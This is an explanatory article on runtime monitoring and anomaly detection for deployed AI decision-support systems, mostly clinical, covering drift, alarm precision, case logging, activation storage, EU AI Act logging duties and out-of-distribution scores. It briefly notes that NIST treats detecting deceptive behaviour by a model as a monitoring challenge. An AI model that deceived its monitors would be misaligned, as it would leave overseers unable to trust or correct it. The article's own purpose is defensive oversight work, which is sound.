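# Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection for deployed AI decision-support systems

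## Decision-support systems, their failures and how a monitor is judged

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Runtime monitoring means recording the system's inputs and outputs while people use it after release, comparing both with what the developers expected, and raising a signal when something may be wrong. Anomaly detection is the part of monitoring that looks for unusual cases, unusual patterns across many cases, or unusual activity inside the model. A monitor is a procedure that does any of this alongside the running system.

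Many of the best-documented decision-support systems are in medicine, where they are usually called clinical decision support systems. They range from simple reminders to complex risk prediction, according to *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic error, describes a system for heart disease that combined hospital records, test results and electrocardiograms with clinical guidelines, and automatically recommended a test or treatment when a clinician entered an order. The clinician remains responsible throughout. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an analysis of liability for flawed systems, explains that the law requires clinicians to exercise their own judgement whether or not a system advises them.

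Risk models and language models for triage pose different monitoring problems. A risk model takes a fixed set of fields from a patient's record, such as age, pulse and laboratory values, and returns a number, such as a 30% chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A language model for triage takes free text, often a conversation, and recommends how urgently the patient needs care. The risk model's number can be compared with what later happened to the patient. The language model's advice is harder to score, and the model may answer the same question differently the second time.

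Good results before release do not show how well either kind will work in use. Kanhere, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, tested six language models on emergency triage, using both completed patient records and nurse–patient conversations that stopped at five successive points. They measured agreement with reference urgency labels by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Every model did worse on the partial conversations than on the completed records. On the same conversations, three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, while the best model scored 0.295. The size of the gap in a real emergency department is uncertain, because a language model wrote 425 of the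 475 conversations. Still, a hospital that had seen only the completed-record results would have expected much better performance.

### Operators and maintainers

The operator is the person who receives the advice and decides the case, such as a radiologist reading a scan. The maintainer is the person or team that watches the system across many cases and can change it or switch it off. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In what they call real-time oversight, someone corrects or overrides a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone studies aggregate data, often over days or weeks, and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. They add a compliance layer for the people who enforce regulations and contracts.

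Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that highlights suspected bleeding on head CT scans and attaches a probability. The radiologist needs to know within minutes whether to trust that probability for this patient, and a chart of long-term changes does little to help. The clinical safety officer needs to know whether the probabilities have crept upward since the spring, and can learn almost nothing about that from one odd scan. Gaube and colleagues also point out that an overseer needs both understanding and control to intervene. An overseer who can see a fault but has no authority to act on it carries responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

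In practice, two organisations often share the maintainer's role. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns tracking of drift and technical stability to the developer, and checking that the clinical workflow is safe to the adopting organisation, so each holds data that the other lacks.

The operator need not be a professional either. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on whether to seek care, and the patient decides without a clinician. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses. The advice was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies. It was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, as the American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence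 Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The test used written cases rather than real patients, but a lay operator is poorly placed to notice either kind of error.

### How a sound system fails after release

A decision-support system can pass its tests and still fail after deployment. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications on monitoring, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the problem in medical AI.

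The simplest failure is a broken data feed. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values, corrupted data and bugs in the pipeline, the automated process that carries data to the model. Suppose a hospital laboratory starts to report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1.0 then arrives as 88. A model built for the old unit may report a high kidney risk for healthy people, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

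A single case can also be out-of-distribution, meaning far from anything in the training data, while everything else runs normally. Guan and colleagues cite an extreme laboratory result and an unreadable image as examples. The model still returns an answer, which may be both confident and wrong.

Drift affects the whole stream of cases. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome that the model predicts. P(X) is then how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how often the outcome follows from a given input. Guan and colleagues separate three forms by what changes and what stays fixed:

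- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Developers train a model on elderly patients and a hospital uses it on younger ones. The same findings still point to the same disease, but the training data held few such patients, so the estimates for them may be poor.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A model from a time when a disease was rare stays in use during an outbreak. Sick patients look as they did before; there are more of them.
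- Concept drift, which Guan and colleagues call concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. A new clinical guideline alters who counts as having the disease, so the same record now calls for a different label.

Terminology for drift varies. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions, which are much easier to observe than the true frequency of the disease. Different forms of drift can also occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which both the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors changed.

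Sometimes the model itself changes. A vendor's update may improve one ability at the expense of another. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Part of that may be ordinary randomness, since a language model can also change its answer between two runs on the same day, and a different answer is not always worse. The practical problem for a maintainer is that the hospital's own data would show no shift.

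Finally, people can misuse correct advice. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to health-care providers, describes one such risk. The software looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke, and flags suspicious scans so that a physician reads them sooner. It cannot rule out a blockage, and some products may not cover every vessel. Real-world use suggested to the FDA that providers might not know these limits and might rely on the software for diagnosis. The FDA warned of possible injury and death but gave no count of cases. A monitor that checks only whether the flags are right would miss this misuse, because every flag may be right. Detecting it requires a record of what the physician did next. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without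 checking it enough, makes such misuse more likely.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can stay silent on a real failure or raise an alarm on a sound case. Three ratios describe how often it does each:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that set off an alarm: true alarms ÷ all failures.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that set off an alarm: false alarms ÷ all sound cases.
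- Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure: true alarms ÷ all alarms.

In an invented example, a hospital system handles 2,000 cases a day. Its advice contains a harmful error in 20 of them and is sound in the other 1,980. A monitor with 90% sensitivity catches 18 of the errors and misses 2.

| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 18 | 18 |
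| False alarms per day | 99 | about 20 |
| All alarms per day | 117 | about 38 |
| Precision | 15% | 48% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, roughly six alarms in seven are false. The rate sounds low, but it applies to 1,980 cases, while the sensitivity applies to only 20. In general, if a fraction *b* of cases are failures,

precision = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ (sensitivity × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

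When failures are this rare, higher sensitivity barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 20 errors at the 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of only 17%. To reach 90% precision while catching 18 errors, it could raise only 2 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If there were 2 harmful errors a day instead of 20, the monitor at the 1% rate would have a precision of about 8%. Where a maintainer sets the alarm threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

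Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 1,980 of 2,000 cases, or 99%. The monitor with the 5% false-positive rate is right on only 1,899, about 95%, but is plainly more useful.

Researchers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen sound case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect how rare failures are. The two settings in the table, treated as separate monitors that output only yes or no, have AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.945 when ties count as half. A reader might judge them about equally good, though one has three times the precision of the other.

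Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of patients with a stated risk of 80% should turn out to have the condition. Calibration matters for the decision-support model and for any monitor that reports a probability. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may understate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. If this is pure label shift, the true odds at the second hospital are (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25 times the stated odds, so a patient with a stated risk of 30% has a true risk of about 49%. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC don't change. Similarly, over their nine years, the kidney-injury models kept ranking patients about as well as before while their probabilities became less accurate.

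All of these measures require knowing which cases were failures. The invented example specifies the 20 errors, but in a working hospital the outcome label, which shows whether the advice was right, may arrive weeks later or never.

### NIST's survey of monitoring practice

Routine monitoring appears to be rare, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

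The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, examined the obstacles to monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The study began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories that drew partly on suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 attendees at a session of its AI Consortium. (Those figures total 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of over 250.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the participants' quotations come from notes.

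The outcome was six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring covers whether the system still works as intended, including drift and changed model versions. Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure and whether the service runs steadily. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, as in the case of the misread stroke software. The other three are security (attacks and deliberate misuse), compliance (laws, regulations and standards) and large-scale impacts (wide downstream effects on people).

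Rao and colleagues then sorted the difficulties into gaps, meaning areas that get too little attention, and barriers, meaning known obstacles. Three gaps cut across all six categories: a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools, a lack of direct visibility into a model's properties (such as its components and its use of data), and immature channels for sharing information, including incident reports. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and they did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Some had no plan for responding to an anomaly. Within functionality monitoring, the gaps are how to compare models systematically and how to choose baselines and thresholds, meaning the starting level of performance and how far it must fall before someone reviews the system. Drift detection and missing outcome labels count as barriers.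 Rao and colleagues admit that the line between gaps and barriers is thin. They class the detection of deceptive behaviour by a model as a barrier, while the announcement on NIST's website, *New Report*, lists it as a gap.

Human factors monitoring has the longest list of gaps, including how users behave with a system and how people and the system change each other over time. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean the area is relatively underexplored. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on what participants chose to bring up, and the number of remarks doesn't measure how often each kind of failure happens. The survey also concentrates on generative AI, so its findings fit the triage language model more closely than the risk model. Rao and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kemell and colleagues, who study the ethics of machine-learning systems, that even where standards are missing,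 usable monitoring techniques may already exist in research that describes them in other terms.

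## Recording the decision pathway

Finding the cause of a failure takes a fuller record than counting how often failures occur does. The decision pathway runs from the source data through the model and the display to the operator's action and its outcome. Observability is how well someone can work out the pathway's state from its records. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes, where it has an exact definition.

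### Observability in control theory and in software

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960. In its simplest form, a system has a state *x*, a list of *n* numbers that fully describes it at one moment, and sensors that report an output *y*:

*x*(t+1) = *A x*(t), *y*(t) = *C x*(t).

The matrix *A* maps each state to the next, and *C* maps the state to the sensor readings. The system is observable if a finite run of outputs uniquely determines the starting state. This holds exactly when the matrices *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, stacked vertically, have rank *n*, meaning that the outputs supply *n* independent equations.

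The state of a train moving at constant speed is its position and its speed. If a position sensor reads 100 metres and, one second later, 120 metres, we know the train is at 120 metres and travelling at 20 metres per second. A speedometer would read 20 every second wherever the train started, so we could not work out the train's position from its readings, however long the recording.

Very different patients can have a risk score of 30%, so nobody can work back from the score to the inputs. An engineer who has the inputs and the exact model, however, can recompute every number inside the model. In that narrow sense, a model on the hospital's own computers is fully observable, but most individual numbers inside a neural network have no known meaning. Recomputing them also doesn't show whether a nurse ever opened the screen with the score.

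Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, for what they can learn from three kinds of record. Logs are timestamped entries for single events. Metrics are numbers summed or averaged over time, such as requests per minute. Traces follow one request through all the programs that handle it. Engineers can use these records to locate many faults in ordinary software because the faults cause errors or delays. But a learned model can give harmful advice without an error or delay, and the log entry then looks the same as one for good advice. An average risk score can stay level while the model overestimates the risk for one group of patients and underestimates it for another. A trace may show that the model received a laboratory value and answered in 40 milliseconds, but not how the value affected the answer. The records may also be scattered, and Rao and colleagues list logging across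 distributed infrastructure among the challenges of monitoring.

The basic monitor that Naveed and colleagues describe captures only the model's inputs and predictions. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives an example of why this is too little. An online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, triggering a drift alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without notice, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The engineer cannot tell which from the alert alone, and also needs to know when each input was last updated, whether the data-loading programs reported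 errors, and which campaigns were running.

Fully observing a decision pathway would require recording the inputs, the exact model, the condition of the data feeds, relevant events outside the system, and what people saw and did. No hospital is likely to keep all of this, but a good record of each case comes reasonably close.

### The record for one case

In an invented example, a sepsis model scores a ward patient at 14:05. The score falls just below the warning threshold, and the patient develops sepsis that night.

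| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source data and its age | Lactate 1.1 mmol/L, from blood drawn at 06:10; pulse 112, measured at 14:02; no white-cell count |
| Transformed features | Lactate 1.1; pulse 112; white-cell count filled in with the hospital's median |
| Model and configuration | Model version 3.2; configuration 41, in use since 1 March |
| Raw score | 27% |
| Threshold | 30% (25% before 1 March), so no warning |
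| Monitor readings | Input check normal; data-age check switched off |
| Display | "27%" in grey on the ward list, which a nurse opened at 14:20 |
| Operator's action | No further tests ordered; no reason entered |
| Outcome | Sepsis diagnosed at 23:40; confirmed by chart review nine days later |

A log of only inputs and predictions would show a normal lactate, a score of 27% and nothing unusual. The fuller record gives the maintainer three leads: the lactate was eight hours old, the model received a typical white-cell count in place of a missing one, and the system would have warned under the threshold used before March.

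Source data should be recorded with two times, when staff took the measurement and when it reached the system, because a recent message can contain an old result. The transformed features are the numbers the model received after unit conversion and filling in missing values. If a laboratory switches its creatinine units, comparing these numbers with the source data shows whether the conversion failed. The version entry should cover the data preparation code and the settings as well as the model, because changing a threshold can alter the advice even if the model stays the same.

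If the system records the raw score, a maintainer can calculate how many warnings any other threshold would have produced. Predicting the effect on patients is harder, because staff would have responded to the extra warnings. Reviewers also need to read the action and outcome together, because the action can change the outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm.

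The system must keep this record for every case, including those with no warning, because sensitivity depends on missed failures as well as detected ones. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has a similarly broad definition of an event, which includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a laboratory result that never arrives.

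### What a language model adds

A triage language model needs the same record and several further entries:

- The whole prompt, including the developer's hidden instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation.
- The text of any documents that the system retrieved. A link is not enough, because a hospital may revise the guideline behind it.
- Every tool call, such as a request to a dose calculator, with the values sent and the result returned.
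- The sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words.
- The chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, where the system makes it available.

The sampling settings matter because a language model usually chooses at random among possible next tokens (words or parts of words). It gives each token *i* a score *zᵢ* and picks it with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*),

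where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only "urgent" and "routine" are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "urgent" in 73% of runs, and at 0.5 in 88%. A maintainer who sees one "routine" answer cannot tell how typical it was without knowing the temperature.

The record should hold the exact answer that the operator saw, because a later run may not reproduce it. Two runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that handles several requests together may change the order of its additions with the load, and the resulting small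 differences can change which token scores highest when two scores are close.

### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

A maintainer needs different records to establish what happened, to rerun the computation, and to find out why the model gave its answer.

Reconstruction requires the case record above but not a working copy of the model. It is also the aim of the draft CEN standard, in which traceability under the EU AI Act means that a provider or an authority can use the logs to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account must let them verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

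Replaying the software's part of a decision requires the stored inputs, the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the code that prepared the inputs, the software libraries, any random seed and sometimes the same type of hardware. The doctor's part can't be replayed, since showing the same doctor the case a month later does not repeat the decision. Any reasons the doctor had therefore need to be recorded at the time.

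Explaining a model's output requires evidence about what the model would have done with other inputs. Suppose a hospital's image model gives a chest X-ray a 91% probability of pneumonia, and the maintainer replays the case and gets exactly the same result. The image shows a cloudy patch in the lung and the printed label of a portable scanner, which staff use for patients too ill to leave the ward. Such patients had pneumonia more often in the training data, so the model may have relied on the patch, the label or both. The replay would give the same result in each case because it only computes the output for that one image.

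To tell these possibilities apart, the maintainer can cover the label and run the model again. A fall from 91% to 35% would suggest that the label mattered a great deal. This evidence is imperfect because the model may never have seen an image with a blanked-out corner and may react to the blank itself. Covering an equal area in another corner is a useful control. Replay makes experiments like these possible, though it doesn't provide the explanation by itself.

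Finding out how the model came to rely on the label requires examining its training. The aai-institute guide *Record-keeping* recommends that engineers use experiment tracking to trace a model to its training data, give each dataset a unique identifier, and use a run identifier to reconstruct how they produced the model.

### The cost of keeping activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Some monitors read them directly, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Storing all activations would allow a maintainer to run monitors developed later on past cases, but the volume is large. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released language model with about 7.6 billion weights, has 28 layers that each pass on 3,584 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, these outputs take up about 200 kilobytes per token.

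28 × 3,584 × 2 bytes = 200,704 bytes, or about 0.2 MB per token.

A case with 2,000 tokens of prompt and answer then takes about 400 MB, while its text takes roughly 8 kB. At 2,000 cases a day, the hospital would store about 800 GB daily and 147 TB in six months. These figures cover only the output of each layer. Including the 18,944 intermediate numbers that each layer of this model computes per token would make the total about six times as large.

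Random sampling is the simplest way to store less data. Keeping 1% of cases reduces the volume to 8 GB a day. However, if 20 of the 2,000 daily cases contain a harmful error, the sample includes one of them only every five days on average.

A summary takes even less space. The output of one layer at the last token takes about 7 kB per case, but the maintainer has to choose the layer in advance, and a later monitor may need a different one. Averaging over all the tokens can hide an unusual token, because one token among 2,000 moves the average by only 1/2,000 of its own deviation.

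The system can also hold activations briefly in memory and store them only when a monitor raises an alarm. At 117 alarms a day, as in the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, this takes about 47 GB a day. However, it loses the failures that the monitor missed, which a maintainer most needs in order to improve the monitor. Also storing a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm recovers some of these failures. With a 1% sample, each stored case represents about 100 cases, so the maintainer can still estimate how many failures go unnoticed, although this is slow when the monitor misses two a day.

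For a model that the hospital runs itself, recomputing activations is usually better than storing them. The hospital keeps the text of every case and one copy of each model version, about 15 GB for a model of this size. When a question arises about a case, an engineer runs the recorded prompt and answer through the same version and reads the activations. Random sampling causes no difficulty because the answer is already fixed, though small rounding differences remain. Each recomputation also takes processor time, so a monitor that must act within seconds still needs to read the activations live.

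### Privacy and models hosted by others

A complete case record is also a detailed medical file. Free-text prompts often contain names and family circumstances. Deleting the text but keeping the model's activations does not make the record anonymous, because researchers can sometimes recover parts of the text from the activations. Hospitals can replace names with codes and store the key separately, limit who may open the full record, and delete the bulky parts earlier than the rest. They need to keep some link to the patient so that they can match the outcome to the case when it becomes available.

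European data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The EU AI Act leaves those rules in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes a narrow exception that lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data will not do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

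When another company hosts the model, the hospital may have no access to the weights or activations and may receive only a summary of the written reasoning. It can still store its own prompts, the answers, the request identifiers and whatever version name the company reports. If the company changes the model without changing that name, or withdraws the old version, the hospital can no longer run an exact replay. Under Article 25(4) of the amended AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The article does not specify any type of record, so it is uncertain whether these agreements will cover activations.

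### Logging and monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. When a hospital buys software, the vendor is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a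 match, and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for a sepsis model, so its provider must decide whether the raw score or the clinician's response counts as relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment did not change this article. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, for the logs they control. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use.

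The legal minimum of six months' retention may be far too short in medicine. A cancer that an image model missed may not be found until the next screening, two or three years later. Where harm is irreversible, the draft CEN standard is stricter and requires records to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. CEN sent the draft out for comment in May 2026 and may still change it.

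Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data from deployers, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission must issue guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

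The same amendment postponed the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage of patients, these articles will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also gives the new date. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which lists product laws such as the one on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A sepsis model that needs outside certification as a medical device would normally belong to this group. The Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for such products where the product law already gives equal or better protection.

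It is less clear when Article 72 applies. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements against which a provider would check compliance, so in practice the duty probably begins when those provisions take effect.

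Systems on the market before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A deployer that has the logs may still be unable to use them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems concerned and that someone knows how to retrieve the records.

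## Checking whether a single case is unlike the training data

A monitor with access to each case's inputs can compare them with the model's training data and flag an out-of-distribution case before the operator acts on the model's advice. The comparison doesn't require outcome labels, so it works from the first day of use.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways an input can be unfamiliar. For a hypothetical model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and heart failure, a collapsed lung is a novelty. The true class is missing from the model's list, so any answer is wrong. A grainy image from a failing detector is a covariate shift, and still has a right answer. Pneumonia in a patient with one lung is a semantic shift, meaning a known class with unusual attributes. An adversarial input is one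 that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail with high confidence.

### Range and schema checks

The simplest checks don't use the model. A schema check confirms that every required field is present and has the right type, format and unit. A range check confirms that each number is physically possible. An upper limit of 30 mg/dL for creatinine would catch the earlier unit error, which produced a value of 88. For images, the software can read the file header and reject a knee X-ray sent to a chest model, provided the header is correct. Naveed and colleagues list missing constraints on input data among the causes of data-quality faults.

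Range checks miss wrong values that are still possible. A blood glucose of 20 mmol/L is very high, about 360 mg/dL. If the unit is lost and the system reads the value as 20 mg/dL, it becomes a dangerously low glucose, but the range check passes it because real patients do have such values. Range checks also miss implausible combinations. An age of 4 and a weight of 90 kg are each ordinary, and only a rule that compares the two fields will catch the pair. Someone has to think of each such rule in advance, which is not practical for an image with a million pixels.

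### Four scores

For images and other complex inputs, researchers usually compute a score from the model itself. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an input *x*, the network's last layer outputs a number *zᵢ* for each class *i*. The layer before it outputs a list of numbers *h*(*x*), called features, which summarise the input. Each score below is higher for more unusual inputs.

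The maximum class probability is the simplest starting point:

*s*(*x*) = 1 − maxᵢ *pᵢ*.

The class probabilities *pᵢ* come from applying the formula for a language model's token probabilities to the classifier's outputs, with a temperature of 1. The score relies on the classifier spreading probability more evenly across the classes when the input is unfamiliar.

The energy score uses the overall size of the outputs:

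*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*),

where *T* is again the temperature, often 1. Suppose a two-class model gives outputs of 10 and 6 for one image and 4 and 0 for another. The top class gets 98.2% both times, so the maximum class probability cannot separate the images. Their energies are −10.02 and −4.02, which makes the second image the more unusual one. The assumption is that familiar inputs produce larger outputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every output leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

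The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the nearest class average, in units that allow for the normal spread:

*M*(*x*) = minᵢ (*h*(*x*) − *μᵢ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μᵢ*).

Here *μᵢ* is the average of the features over the training cases of class *i*, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those class averages. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 16 and 0.25, a case 4 units from the average along the first feature scores 4² ÷ 16 = 1, while a case 2 units away along the second scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16. The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, with the same covariance matrix for every class.

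The nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption about shape. It is the distance from *h*(*x*) to the features of the *k*-th nearest training case:

*Dₖ*(*x*) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖.

With *k* = 1, a single odd training case can make a strange input look familiar, and a larger *k* reduces this risk. The score is reliable only if distance between features reflects real similarity. The hospital must also keep features from the training patients, which a vendor may be unwilling or unable to supply.

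### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar case

A classifier can give a probability near 100% to an input that resembles nothing in its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this almost always happens for a large family of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, so the network is a set of such formulas, each applying to one region of inputs.

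An input multiplied by a growing number *t* eventually stays inside one patch, as *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains, and the outputs become *tVx* + *a*. The gap between two outputs then changes linearly with *t*. If the gap is 0.5*t* − 1, the model gives the first of two classes a probability of 50% at *t* = 2, 88% at *t* = 6 and 99.99% at *t* = 20, although no training case supports the last figure. Confidence approaches 100% as *t* grows, except for inputs whose largest outputs grow at exactly the same rate.

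Pixels have a maximum value, so an image cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. A laboratory value in the wrong unit has no such limit unless a range check sets one. Training can also reduce confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to do this with little effect on ordinary test error. The 2023 paper adds a class whose probability is higher than all the others far from the data.

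Neither argument applies to an unfamiliar input that lands close to the training cases in feature space. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because the training task never required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

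### From a score to a decision

A Mahalanobis distance of 40 means little by itself. A conformal p-value turns it into a rank by comparing it with the scores of *n* calibration cases, which are ordinary cases that nobody used in training:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration cases scoring at least as high) ÷ (*n* + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, *p* = (4 + 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.005. A new case from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. A monitor that raises an alarm when *p* ≤ 0.01 therefore has an expected false-positive rate of at most 1% on familiar cases, or about 20 false alarms a day at a hospital with 2,000 such cases a day. The actual rate depends on which calibration cases the hospital happened to draw. With 999 calibration cases, the rate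 has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 6 alarms a day.

The p-value is not the probability that the case is familiar or that the advice is wrong. Its guarantee holds even if the score is useless. A monitor that scored cases at random would meet the guarantee by flagging 1% of familiar cases, but it would also flag only 1% of unfamiliar ones.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability: the calibration cases and the new case must be such that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any set of scores. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. It can fail in several ways:

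- The calibration cases also served as training cases. Their scores are then usually too low, and ordinary new cases look strange.
- Staff left blurred or incomplete scans out of the calibration set, although such scans occur every day.
- The 999 scans come from 50 patients. A new patient's scan is not interchangeable with repeated scans of the same people.
- The vendor has updated the model since calibration, or the whole stream of cases has drifted.

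Even when exchangeability holds, the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all patients. If 1% of the patients are children and their scans all score higher than adult scans, the monitor may flag nearly every child and almost no adults. Separate calibration sets for children and adults solve this, but they require collecting enough scans of children.

### Abstention

When a monitor flags a case, the system can abstain, meaning it withholds its advice and leaves the case to the clinician. The display has to show that the system abstained, because otherwise a missing warning looks like a sign of low risk.

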